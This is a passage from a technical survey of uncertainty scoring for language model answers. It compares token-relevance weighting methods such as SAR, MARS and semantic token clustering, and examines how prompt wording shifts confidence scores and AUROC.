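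Ielanskyi and colleagues similarly conclude that adjusting token probabilities by semantic importance is counterproductive in most settings. When they measured correctness by the average over several model judges, TokenSAR ranked among the top three scores in 6% of cases, SAR in 13% and SentSAR in 44%. TokenSAR did no better than 6% under any correctness function they tested. The SentSAR formula in their appendix would make agreement raise uncertainty, but the text describes the opposite effect, so the formula is probably misprinted.

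In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SAR performed at about chance level or below on math problems. With Llama 3.2 1B, its AUROC was 0.446 on MATH500, 0.503 on GSM8K and 0.431 on DeepScaleR. Solution length alone did much better on all three, and SAR's normalized weights discard most of the information about length. A general similarity model may also rate two solutions as nearly identical when they differ in one decisive number.

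### What SAR costs

TokenSAR needs one run of the similarity model for every token in the answer. For five answers of 30 tokens each, SAR makes 150 comparisons for the token weights and another 10 to compare the answers in pairs.

Of the SAR variants, Duan and colleagues timed only SentSAR. With five samples from Vicuna-13B, it took 7.86 seconds per question, including 2.58 for the similarity model, while semantic entropy took 6.78. With two samples, SentSAR took 2.64 seconds, half as long as predictive entropy with five, and its average AUROCs were higher, at 0.708 against 0.692 on SciQ and 0.685 against 0.657 on TriviaQA.

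Cao and colleagues' timings also cover the token weights. On Natural Questions, TokenSAR added 9% to 19% to answer generation time, while predictive entropy, which needs extra samples, added 236% to 303%. Across their three question sets, SAR's added time was 13% to 30% greater than SentSAR's. These answers were short, and the time needed to compute the weights grows faster than answer length, because doubling the length doubles the number of deletions and also gives the similarity model more text to read each time.

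### Where deletion picks the wrong tokens

Deleting tokens one at a time can underrate important tokens when an answer repeats itself. If the Sydney sentence named the city twice, deleting either mention would leave the other in place, so both would get low relevance scores. The weight would shift to words like "capital", where the model was confident.

Tokens are also often only parts of words. If a tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", deleting either one leaves a broken word, and the similarity model must rate text unlike its training data. Cao and colleagues argue that a single token may carry too little meaning to assess alone.

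A more basic problem is that the chain rule assigns surprisal to the first token where the possible answers differ, which may be an unimportant one. Suppose a model can answer "It is an elephant" or "It is a tiger", with a probability of 0.5 for each article and 0.99 for every other token. After "an", the animal is nearly certain. With weights of 0.03 on "an", 0.85 on "elephant" and 0.12 on the rest, TokenSAR is about 0.03, although the answer's probability is only about 0.5. The sequence surprisal of 0.72 reflects this uncertainty, but the relevance weights remove nearly all of it from the score.

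Words like "maybe" and "wait" raise the same problem in reasoning traces. Deleting one barely changes the meaning of a solution, but Devic and colleagues found that counting such words helps predict errors.

The opposite mistake can occur when a relevant token has a high surprisal only because its meaning can be worded in several ways. Cao and colleagues give the example of a model that splits its probability between "TV" and "television". Deleting "TV" from the answer changes the meaning a lot, so TokenSAR gives it a large weight and magnifies surprisal that comes from a harmless choice between synonyms. At each step, their own method adds up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings or matching beginnings. On Natural Questions, this raised the average AUROC of sequence probability from 0.753 to 0.794, without sampling or relevance weights.

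## Weights tied to the question or the task: MARS and later methods

A word's relevance depends on the question as well as on the sentence. In "Paris is the capital of France", the word "Paris" is the answer if the question is "What is the capital of France?", and the other words repeat the question. If the question is "Which country has Paris as its capital?", the answer is "France" and "Paris" is filler.

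SAR's deletion test captures this only weakly. It includes the prompt in the texts it compares, but a general similarity model measures how much two texts have in common, not whether both answer the question.

### Masking phrases and checking the answer

In *MARS* (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring), Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) replaced the similarity model with BEM, an existing model trained to grade answers. BEM takes a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns the probability that the candidate is correct. MARS gives BEM the language model's full answer as the reference and, as the candidate, the same answer with a phrase masked. If BEM still returns a high probability, the phrase contributed little to answering the question.

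The method has four steps:

1. Split the answer into phrases, so that "William" and "Shakespeare" stay together.
2. Mask each phrase in turn, and subtract BEM's output from 1. A phrase that the answer cannot do without gets a value near 1.
3. Convert these values into importances that add up to 1, using a softmax with a temperature of 0.01, and divide each phrase's importance equally among its tokens. Write $u_l$ for the result.
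4. Mix this importance half and half with a uniform weight:

$$w_l = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_l}{2}$$

MARS raises each token's probability to the power $w_l$ and multiplies the results. In terms of surprisal, this gives

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l s_l = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S}{L} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l s_l$$

The score is the midpoint between the length-normalized surprisal and the average surprisal weighted by token importance. As in TokenSAR, the weights add up to 1, so the score doesn't grow with length.

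The low softmax temperature makes the importances very uneven. If masking one phrase gives a value of 0.95 and masking another gives 0.90, the first phrase gets $e^{0.05/0.01} \approx 148$ times the importance of the second. One phrase will often receive nearly all the importance.

In the earlier Paris and Sydney sentences, that phrase would be the city's name. Each sentence has six tokens, so the name gets a weight of 0.58 and every other token gets 0.08. The true sentence then scores 0.14 and the false one 0.52, so MARS, like TokenSAR, ranks the true one as safer. The one-word answer "Paris" still scores 0.51.

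Running BEM once per phrase is slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model that finds the phrases and predicts their importance in one pass. They estimate that the extra compute and memory are about 1.5% of what a 7-billion-parameter language model uses.

### What MARS added to length normalization

Bakman and colleagues tested MARS on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQA with five models of 7 or 13 billion parameters (three versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon). GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were correct. They took three scores that divide by length and replaced the division with MARS weights. These are AUROCs averaged over the five models:

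| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized surprisal | 0.700 | 0.673 | 0.647 |
| The same with MARS | 0.748 | 0.696 | 0.660 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalized | 0.701 | 0.664 | 0.640 |
| The same with MARS | 0.752 | 0.691 | 0.657 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.791 | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| The same with MARS | 0.804 | 0.726 | 0.697 |

MARS helped in all 45 combinations of score, model and dataset. The largest gains were 0.058 for length-normalized surprisal, 0.062 for predictive entropy and 0.015 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy probably gains less because grouping answers by meaning already removes part of the effect of wording.

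Bakman and colleagues argue that a single answer scored with MARS can compete with plain semantic entropy, which needs several samples. MARS closes about half of the gap to plain semantic entropy on TriviaQA, but plain semantic entropy still has a higher AUROC for every model on every dataset, by 0.02 to 0.04 on average.

All the baselines divide by length, so these results don't show whether MARS beats plain sequence surprisal. This comparison matters because sequence surprisal did better than the length-normalized version in the tests by Cao and colleagues, and the difference was clear on Natural Questions and WebQuestions.

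Masking whole phrases instead of single tokens accounts for about half of the gain over length-normalized surprisal on TriviaQA. For Llama 2 7B, length-normalized surprisal had an AUROC of 0.702. Masking one token at a time raised it to 0.725, and masking phrases raised it to 0.751. The corresponding values for Mistral were 0.726, 0.753 and 0.780.

The gain from MARS nearly disappeared on medical questions. Bakman and colleagues worked with medical professionals to select 415 questions from an exam dataset, choosing ones that a model could answer without seeing the options. MARS raised the AUROC of length-normalized surprisal from 0.624 to 0.629 and that of semantic entropy from 0.629 to 0.645. Chance could easily produce differences this small in a set of this size. The researchers suggest that medical answers are harder to score because they contain several sentences of explanation.

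Several of the same researchers later developed LARS (Learnable Response Scoring), which replaces the hand-written formula with a trained model. The model predicts whether an answer is correct from the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities. Like the network that Gupta and colleagues trained for cascades, it can learn how to combine the token probabilities, but it needs training answers labelled for correctness.

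### Dropping function words

A simpler approach is to exclude some tokens in advance. *Claim-conditioned probability*, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves out function words such as "the" and "of". For the remaining words, it uses an entailment model to check which of the language model's alternatives preserve the meaning, so that a choice between synonyms doesn't count as uncertainty.

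Cao and colleagues' *semantic token clustering* has the same aim but needs no entailment model. Before any questions arrive, it sorts the whole vocabulary into 16,000 clusters of tokens with similar *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens inside the language model. When the model writes a token, the method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens in that token's cluster, plus the probability of any token that matches the beginning of the text that follows. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the product of these sums. Like claim-conditioned probability, the method excludes function words.

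Suppose a model writes "television", which has a probability of 0.35, while "TV" has 0.40, "tele" has 0.05 and "radio" has 0.20. The cluster of "television" and "TV" has a combined probability of 0.75, and adding "tele", which matches the beginning of "television", brings the total to 0.80. The surprisal at this position falls from 1.05 to 0.22, and the remainder reflects the probability of "radio".

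These are average AUROCs over six models:

| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.718 |
| Matching beginnings only | 0.760 | 0.883 | 0.731 |
| Clusters only | 0.791 | 0.884 | 0.738 |
| Semantic token clustering | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.745 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.788 | 0.883 | 0.735 |

Token clustering beat claim-conditioned probability in 16 of 18 comparisons and cut the added computing time by an average of 98%. Building the clusters, which is done once per model, took between 1 and 34 minutes. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dropping function words, so the gains are evidence for merging synonyms but not for the function-word list.

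### Keeping only the tokens that decide a function call

A language model agent writes *function calls*, short pieces of code that tell another program to do something, such as look up a price or transfer money. Much of a call is fixed syntax, and Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) used this fact to decide which tokens to score in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*.

They keep a token if the model's choice at that position probably decides whether the call is correct. These choices include:

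- whether to call a function at all
- which function to call
- which parameters to include and what values to give them
- when to stop adding parameters or calls.

The rule drops an equals sign when the syntax requires one, and it drops the rest of a function's name once only one available function matches the part already written. It uses only the model's output and does not need the correct answer.

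Their hand-written rule kept 54% of the tokens in calls by Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral. They also gave GPT-5.2 ten sample calls from each of two models and the code for another call format, and asked it to write the rule for Ministral's format. GPT-5.2's rule kept 57% of the tokens, and the AUROC differed between the two rules by only 0.001 on average.

In one example, a model wrongly adds `year=1882` to a request for the value of a sculpture. The rule keeps the token "year", where the model was somewhat uncertain. It drops a token that opens a list, where the model's probability was split between single and double quotation marks, because either works the same in the program.

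The test covered eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks each call against a known correct one. Across all answerable tasks combined, selecting tokens raised the average AUROC of sequence surprisal from 0.76 to 0.78. The average was higher on nine of the ten task sets and equal on the other. But when Ye and colleagues compared the scores model by model, they found no statistically significant advantage.

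Calibration improved more clearly. When sequence surprisal $S$ was converted into a confidence of $e^{-S}$, the calibration error was 0.147 with all tokens and 0.091 with only the selected ones. Some of this improvement would occur whichever tokens were dropped, because the confidence was too low to begin with and removing any factor below 1 from a product raises it. Dropping the same number of tokens at random would show how much of the improvement depends on the selection rule.

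### Reading weights from a trained encoder

Hand-written rules work for code because its syntax is known in advance. For ordinary language, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) trains a model to recognize when two answers state the same fact, then uses the model's internal vectors as token weights.

The model is an *encoder*, which turns a question and an answer into one vector. Its training data are answers to factual questions, sampled from Llama 3.1 8B and marked correct or incorrect by another language model. For each question, training moves the vectors of two correct answers closer together than those of a correct and an incorrect answer. Since these answers often share most of their wording, the encoder has to rely on the words that state the fact.

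The answer's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, rescaled to length 1. A token with a long vector therefore has more influence on the direction of the average. Hoche and colleagues use this length, or norm, as the token's weight, and apply it to token entropy:

$$w_l = \frac{\lVert h_l \rVert}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} \lVert h_m \rVert}, \qquad U = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l H_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the encoder's vector for token $l$. If all the vectors have the same norm, $U$ is the mean token entropy. The table gives the AUROC for each dataset, averaged over three models. The first three datasets consist of questions about images.

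| Dataset | Mean token entropy | With encoder weights |
|---|---|---|
| AdVQA | 0.608 | 0.636 |
| OKVQA | 0.594 | 0.641 |
| VizWiz | 0.645 | 0.668 |
| HotpotQA | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.769 |
| WebQuestions | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| **Average** | **0.640** | **0.678** |

The gain on TriviaQA is large, but the weights lower the AUROC on HotpotQA, despite the paper's claim that they "strictly" improve scores based on a single answer. This may be because HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, whereas the encoder was trained on simpler questions.

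The norm is also an imperfect measure of importance. An encoder mixes information between positions, so the vector for "is" can carry information about the city name that follows. A large norm would then put weight on "is", where the language model's uncertainty was low, instead of on the city, where it was high.

Hoche and colleagues also measured how much the question matters by retraining the encoder on answers alone and using it to compare sampled answers by meaning. The score's average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742, and it dropped in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. This supports the idea that relevance depends on the question, although the effect is modest and the test concerned whole answers, not token weights.

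### Digits and symbols in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces contain a lot of text that is neither prose nor code. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted the tokens in 660,480 responses by the characters each token contains. The responses were five reasoning models' answers to competition math problems and graduate-level science questions. The entropies below are calculated over the 20 most probable tokens at each position.

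| Token category | Share of all tokens | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 42% | 0.54 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 23% | 0.24 |
| Mathematical symbols | 20% | 0.16 |
| Digits | 15% | 0.05 |

Zhou and colleagues found that the models were more certain of punctuation, symbols and digits than of words in every combination of model and dataset, under all four measures of certainty they tried. A digit is often copied from an earlier line or fixed by a calculation, whereas prose can usually continue in several ways.

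An average over tokens therefore depends on the mixture of categories. If every category has the mean entropy in the table, a trace with 60% words, 20% punctuation, 10% symbols and 10% digits averages 0.39, while a trace with 30% words, 20% punctuation, 25% symbols and 25% digits averages 0.26. The second trace looks a third less uncertain only because it contains more calculation.

Zhou and colleagues removed this effect by averaging within each category and weighting the four averages equally. They measured certainty by the gap between the logits of the most probable and the twentieth most probable token, and tested two kinds of ranking. For right and wrong responses to the same question, the average AUROC rose from 0.615 to 0.626, with gains for four of the five models. For ranking questions by how often the model answers them correctly, a similar measure, for which chance is also 0.5,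 rose from 0.738 to 0.760, with gains for all five.

Equal weighting lowers the share of words from 42% to 25% and raises that of digits from 15% to 25%. This shifts weight toward the tokens with the least uncertainty, whereas removing near-certain filler would shift it away from them. The improvement more likely comes from comparing traces on the same mixture of categories.

Scoring only the final answer is another way to choose tokens. It gave the best AUROC for comparing responses to the same question in four of the five models, with an average of 0.633, but every model ranked questions by difficulty better with tokens from the reasoning or from the summary after it. Dropping the reasoning discards signs that the question was hard for the model.

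### Noise and dilution

Irrelevant tokens can distort an average in two ways. Let $\varphi$ be the share of the total weight that falls on filler, $A$ the average surprisal of the relevant tokens and $F$ the average surprisal of the filler. Then

$$U = (1-\varphi)A + \varphi F$$

*Noise* comes from differences in $F$. For example, two answers may have equally doubtful facts, but one opens with an unusual word. *Dilution* occurs when $F$ is close to zero. The score is then roughly $(1-\varphi)A$, so the filler adds almost nothing but shrinks the contribution of the tokens that matter.

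The table compares a correct answer with a wrong one. Each has one relevant token, with a surprisal of 0.40 in the correct answer and 0.80 in the wrong one. The filler differs from row to row.

| Filler | Sum, correct | Sum, wrong | Average, correct | Average, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| One token each: 1.00 in the correct answer, 0.05 in the wrong one | 1.40 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
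| Tokens at 0.01: one in the correct answer, nine in the wrong one | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Tokens at 0.01: nine in each answer | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Noise reverses the ranking under both the sum and the average. Near-certain filler reverses it only under the average, and only if one answer has more filler than the other. When both have nine filler tokens, the filler makes both average scores much smaller but doesn't change their order.

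This helps explain why token selection barely improved the ranking of function calls. The average token probability in those calls was 0.97, against 0.71 on Natural Questions, and Ye and colleagues found that the remaining uncertainty is concentrated in a few positions. Most of the dropped tokens had almost no surprisal, so leaving them out barely changes the sum. Selection removes noise only from the occasional uncertain piece of syntax, such as the choice of quotation marks. Near-certain syntax distorts an average more than a sum, and on the combined tasks the average had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.76 for the sum.

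Bakman and colleagues' experiments show that dilution can occur within a relevant phrase. If a model writes "Shakespeare" as "Shake" and "speare", the second piece is almost certain after the first. When they gave a phrase's whole importance to its most certain token, the AUROC on TriviaQA fell to 0.699 for Llama 2 7B and 0.722 for Mistral, slightly below the scores without MARS. Giving it to the least certain token produced scores of 0.751 and 0.777, about the same as dividing it equally.

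Zhou and colleagues found the same difference between pieces of a word in reasoning traces. In two-token words, entropy averaged 0.45 at the first piece and 0.05 at the second. But keeping only the first piece of each word or number did not reliably improve the ranking. Later pieces of two- to four-token words make up less than 4% of tokens in their data, so removing them can hardly change an average over a whole trace. In a short answer, however, later pieces can make up half of the important phrase.

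### When the discarded token matters

Any of these methods can give too little weight to a token that decides whether the answer is true. The damage depends on what happens to tokens that the method rates as unimportant:

| Method | Tokens rated as unimportant |
|---|---|
| MARS | Keep at least half of their weight in a plain average |
| Encoder norms | Keep some weight, with no fixed minimum |
| Claim-conditioned probability, semantic token clustering | Function words get no weight |
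| Function-call selection | Tokens outside the rule get no weight |

The clearest danger of dropping function words is losing negations. Cao and colleagues take their list of words to drop from NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language. Its standard English list includes "not" and "no", as well as "before", "after", "above" and "below".

Suppose a model answers a question about combining two medicines. After "It is", it gives "not" a probability of 0.55 and "safe" a probability of 0.45. If it writes "not", the next word is "safe" with probability 0.99. A score that drops "it", "is" and "not" counts only the word "safe", so "It is not safe" gets a surprisal of 0.01 and "It is safe" gets 0.80. The model was almost equally unsure of both answers, but "It is not safe" looks certain because the score ignores "not", the token where the model chose between them.

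A function-word list also removes articles, which carried nearly all the uncertainty in the earlier choice between "an elephant" and "a tiger".

A method is less likely to underweight numbers and units if it masks whole phrases. Masking "5 mg" in a question about a dose removes the answer, so MARS should rate the phrase as important and give weight to both the number and the unit. But an answer such as "5 mg twice a day" has two parts that must both be right, and the low softmax temperature can give nearly all the importance to one of them. MARS limits this effect by spreading half of the total weight evenly across the tokens. In a ten-token answer, a token given almost no importance keeps a weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.10 in a plain average.

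Methods that merge similar tokens need to treat digits carefully. Cao and colleagues keep numerals out of their clusters because different numbers can have similar embeddings. Months and compass directions could pose the same problem, but their method does not exclude them. In math, dropping digits because they are usually near-certain would often remove the final answer.

In a function call, a comma or closing bracket can determine whether the model adds another parameter. The rule by Ye and colleagues keeps those tokens. A general list of unimportant characters would exclude this punctuation, so the score would miss the model's uncertainty about adding `year=1882`.

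A general similarity model does not reliably prevent such mistakes. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave the original and altered answers an average similarity of 0.91, although they contradicted each other. A weighting method that relies on such a model can give a decisive word almost as little weight as an article such as "the".

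Average test results can hide such errors. In a test with 300 wrong answers, each wrong answer contributes 1/300 of the AUROC. If three of them depend on a negation that the method drops, the AUROC falls by at most 0.01, even if all three rank as the safest answers in the set. A researcher could test for this by collecting answers in which the model gave a low probability to a negation, unit or digit, and checking how much weight that token receives.

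## The same answer scored under differently worded prompts

The corrections so far change how a score combines token surprisals, but the surprisals themselves depend on the prompt as well as the answer. The same answer can therefore get a low uncertainty score after one prompt and a high score after another, even though rewording the prompt doesn't change whether the answer is true.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, made an early measurement of this effect. They wrote $N$ versions of each prompt with the same intent, collected the model's response $y_j$ to each version $x_j$, and scored every response under all the other versions. Their index is the average change in length-normalized surprisal:

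$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\big|S(y_j \mid x_i) - S(y_j \mid x_j)\big|}{L_j}$$

For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, changing the template of multiple-choice questions gave an index of 1.05, meaning the geometric mean of the token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.9. Paraphrasing the same questions gave an index of 0.13, or a factor of 1.1. On open-ended tasks, paraphrasing had the larger effect, with an index of 0.41 compared with 0.15 for changing the template.

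The index uses no correctness labels, so it can't show whether these changes harm error detection. For example, all the scores could rise or fall together and keep their order.

### One answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested whether the order changes. They used five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3). The four question sets were TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and four subjects from the exam benchmark MMLU with the answer options removed. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 questions.

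Each model first received a *confidence prompt*, which asks for a short best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. Kim and Kang recorded the answer and the stated confidence, and labelled the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. They then kept all three fixed and changed only the scoring context:

- In the *bare context*, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply begins with the answer itself.
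- In the *"Answer:" slot*, the user's message is the question alone, and the reply begins with "Answer:".
- In the *"Guess:" slot*, the user's message is the confidence prompt, and the reply begins with "Guess:". The model originally produced the answer in this context.

At this stage, the software feeds the model the context and then the fixed answer, one token at a time, rather than having it generate a new answer. At each position, the software records the probability the model gives to the answer's next token, however low. This is called *forced decoding*. The token score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a higher score means more confidence.

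| Score | Mean score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, bare context | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score, "Answer:" slot | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token score, "Guess:" slot | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 | 0.433 |

Scoring the same answer in the "Guess:" slot instead of the bare context raised the mean score almost fivefold and the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 17 of them.

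The prompt used for scoring can therefore determine whether token probabilities or stated confidence looks better. By AUROC, stated confidence does better on average in the bare context and worse in the "Guess:" slot. The better score changed between the two contexts in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in eight of these both intervals excluded a tie. Published comparisons also differ in scoring context. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 studies, of which 11 clearly described the context. Six of these used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five used one that did.

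The calibration errors in the two contexts are almost identical, at 0.309 and 0.308. But the token score was on average too low in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context, and too high in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot.

Larger models show the same effect. For three Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral, the AUROC rose by an average of 0.20 to 0.30. The effect also holds under a different labelling rule. The default rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. With exact matching instead, the average change in AUROC was 0.235, compared with 0.210 on the same datasets under the default rule.

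### Why recalibration and length normalization don't help

A rise of 0.189 in AUROC means that, for every 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, a net gain of about 19 pairs are in the right order. The new context therefore did more than rescale the scores, because rescaling would have kept every pair in the same order and left the AUROC unchanged.

Recalibrating the scores can't undo a change in their order. Kim and Kang fitted a separate isotonic curve in each context and compared Brier scores, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (lower is better). Even after this recalibration, the Brier score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the "Guess:" slot. Applying the curve from one context to the other worsened the Brier score by 0.124 or 0.149, depending on the direction. An operator who rewrites a prompt after setting a threshold therefore needs to set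 the threshold again.

Length normalization doesn't remove the effect either, because the token score that shows it is already length-normalized. The answer's text is the same in both contexts, so dividing by its length shrinks the change in surprisal but doesn't eliminate it. Using the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean shifted the AUROC difference between token score and stated confidence by 0.070 in the bare context and 0.026 in the "Guess:" slot, while changing the context shifted it by 0.189.

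### The instruction and the marker

The "Guess:" slot differs from the bare context in several ways at once. To separate them, Kim and Kang combined four user messages with the two markers at the start of the reply. The *answer-only instruction* asks for a guess as short as possible and says nothing about confidence. These are the average AUROCs of the token score:

| User's message | Reply begins "Answer:" | Reply begins "Guess:" |
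|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Answer-only instruction | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Replacing the plain question with the answer-only instruction raises the AUROC by 0.173 when the reply begins with "Answer:". Moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the reply, which is the only difference between the first two contexts, lowers the AUROC by only 0.019. The move also puts a space before the answer, which can change its first token, so the effect of tokenization must be small too.

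The choice between "Answer:" and "Guess:" matters after a plain question but hardly at all after the answer-only instruction. The effects overlap, so their sizes depend on the order of the changes. For example, the answer-only instruction adds 0.109 instead of 0.173 if the reply begins with "Guess:". Kim and Kang therefore don't assign each part of the prompt a fixed share of the improvement.

When the prompt uses "Guess:", also asking for a probability raises the mean score from 0.663 to 0.732 but leaves the AUROC almost unchanged (0.759 and 0.757), so that request doesn't explain the improvement in ranking. The prompt can therefore make a model look more certain without making its scores better at finding errors.

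### What a bare question leaves open

One explanation is that a plain question doesn't specify the form of the reply. A chat model might write a full sentence, begin with an explanation or give the answer alone. If the model is unlikely to give the answer alone, a short answer gets a low score even when the model's confidence in the fact is high.

For a short answer $y$, the surprisal then has two parts:

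$$S(y \mid x) = -\ln P(\text{short form} \mid x) \;-\; \ln P(y \mid \text{short form}, x)$$

The first part is the cost of the format, and the second reflects the model's uncertainty about which short answer to give. A format cost that was the same for every question would lower all one-token answers by the same factor and keep their order. It does damage when it varies, as in this invented example with one-token answers to two questions:

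| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a short reply to the bare question | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability of this answer among short replies | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Score after the bare question | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Score if an instruction raises the probability of a short reply to 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.48 |

When the prompt is only the question, the wrong answer gets a lower uncertainty score because short replies are more common for that question. Adding the instruction makes the format nearly certain in both cases, so the scores then reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer.

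Length normalization would make the penalty for an unlikely format depend on the answer's length. Suppose a short reply has a probability of 0.10 and, given that format, every token of the answer has a probability of 0.90. A one-token answer scores 0.09, but a four-token answer scores 0.51, because the geometric mean spreads the penalty over four tokens.

This explanation is an interpretation, because Kim and Kang did not measure how much probability the models gave to other formats after a bare question. But their results fit it. The biggest improvement comes from an instruction that rules out full sentences, and the effect nearly disappears on multiple-choice questions where even the baseline prompt asks for a single letter. On those questions, the average change in AUROC was 0.043, and the same score was always the better of the two.

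Older work on multiple choice gives more direct evidence about format. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* adds up the probabilities a model gives the listed options and shows that including the options in the prompt, along with a worked example, raises the total substantially. This makes the model more likely to answer in the expected format, but it did not always improve accuracy, which fell for some models without instruction tuning, such as OPT 30B.

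Results from base models, which have had no instruction tuning, are harder to explain. When Kim and Kang tested the base versions of their five models, the AUROC rose in only nine of 20 combinations. Base models may be less likely to answer a bare question with a polite sentence, which would leave less distortion from formatting to remove. But they often failed to follow the confidence prompt, and one model gave a usable answer to only 12% of the questions, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

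The "Guess:" slot may instead have an advantage because the answers came from it. The models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, so the score in the generating context is the probability of the top-ranked token. In another context, the same token may rank lower.

Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, generated under the answer-only instruction. The AUROC for these answers was 0.573 in the bare context, 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot, and 0.775 in the answer-only prompt. The prompt that generated the answers did best, but the "Guess:" slot, which had not produced them, gave most of the same improvement over the bare context.

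Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that targets this kind of cost. It divides an answer's probability by the probability of the same answer after a generic prompt that leaves out the question. In terms of surprisal, with $x_0$ for the generic prompt, the score is

$$S(y \mid x) - S(y \mid x_0)$$

If the format lowers the answer's score by the same amount under both prompts, the correction removes that effect. It would not do so in the example above, because the effect depended on the question. The correction also helps less when the prompt already settles the format. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, it raised accuracy when the prompt left out the options, but when the prompt included them, it generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing them. Those tests measured which option a model chose, so they don't show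 whether the correction would help rank answers to different questions by uncertainty.

### Rewording the prompt and rewording the answer

The prompt can be reworded, for example from "Answer the question" to "Provide an answer", and so can the answer, for example from "Paris" to "It's Paris". Semantic entropy accounts for reworded answers by grouping sampled answers by meaning, but all the samples come from one prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of rewording the prompt and rewording the answer separately.

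Their measure of *robustness* to the prompt uses ten instructions for each question. If $c_{im}$ is the confidence in the answer to question $i$ under instruction $m$,

$$\text{P-RB} = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Std}_m(c_{im})$$

A value of 1 means that confidence never changes. The standard deviation covers only the instructions whose answers GPT-4o judges to mean the same as the answer to the first instruction.

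*Stability* (A-STB) has the same form, but it keeps the prompt fixed and takes the standard deviation over equivalent answers among ten samples. *Sensitivity* (A-SST) compares how much confidence differs between answers with different meanings with how much it differs between equivalent answers. It is zero for a score that doesn't depend on the answer.

Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on 11 models and four question-answering datasets. The table shows the range of averages across the datasets for five of the methods. *Platt scaling* recalibrates the sequence likelihood with an S-shaped curve. *P(IK)* is a small classifier that uses the model's internal state after the question to predict whether the model's answer will be right.

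| Score | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized sequence likelihood | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.68–0.84 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.68–0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 | 0.60–0.66 |
| P(IK) | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64–0.82 |

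Token probabilities vary little across prompts, with a typical standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.06, but both this measure and robustness depend on the scale of the score. Platt scaling raises robustness from about 0.95 to 0.99 without changing the AUROC or how a model's answers rank. The scaling squeezes the scores into a narrower range, which also shrinks the differences between answers with different meanings. P(IK) is perfectly stable because it is computed without the answer.

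The result looks much milder than Kim and Kang's. For two contexts, the standard deviation is half the difference between the scores, so a change in the mean from 0.149 to 0.732 corresponds to a robustness of at most 0.71. The choice of prompts is probably the main reason for the difference. All ten instructions in the robustness test are requests for a short answer or an answer without explanation, so none is like a bare question. In Kim and Kang's ablation, mean scores for the short-answer prompts were also within 0.17 of one another, whereas the mean rose by 0.58 from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot.

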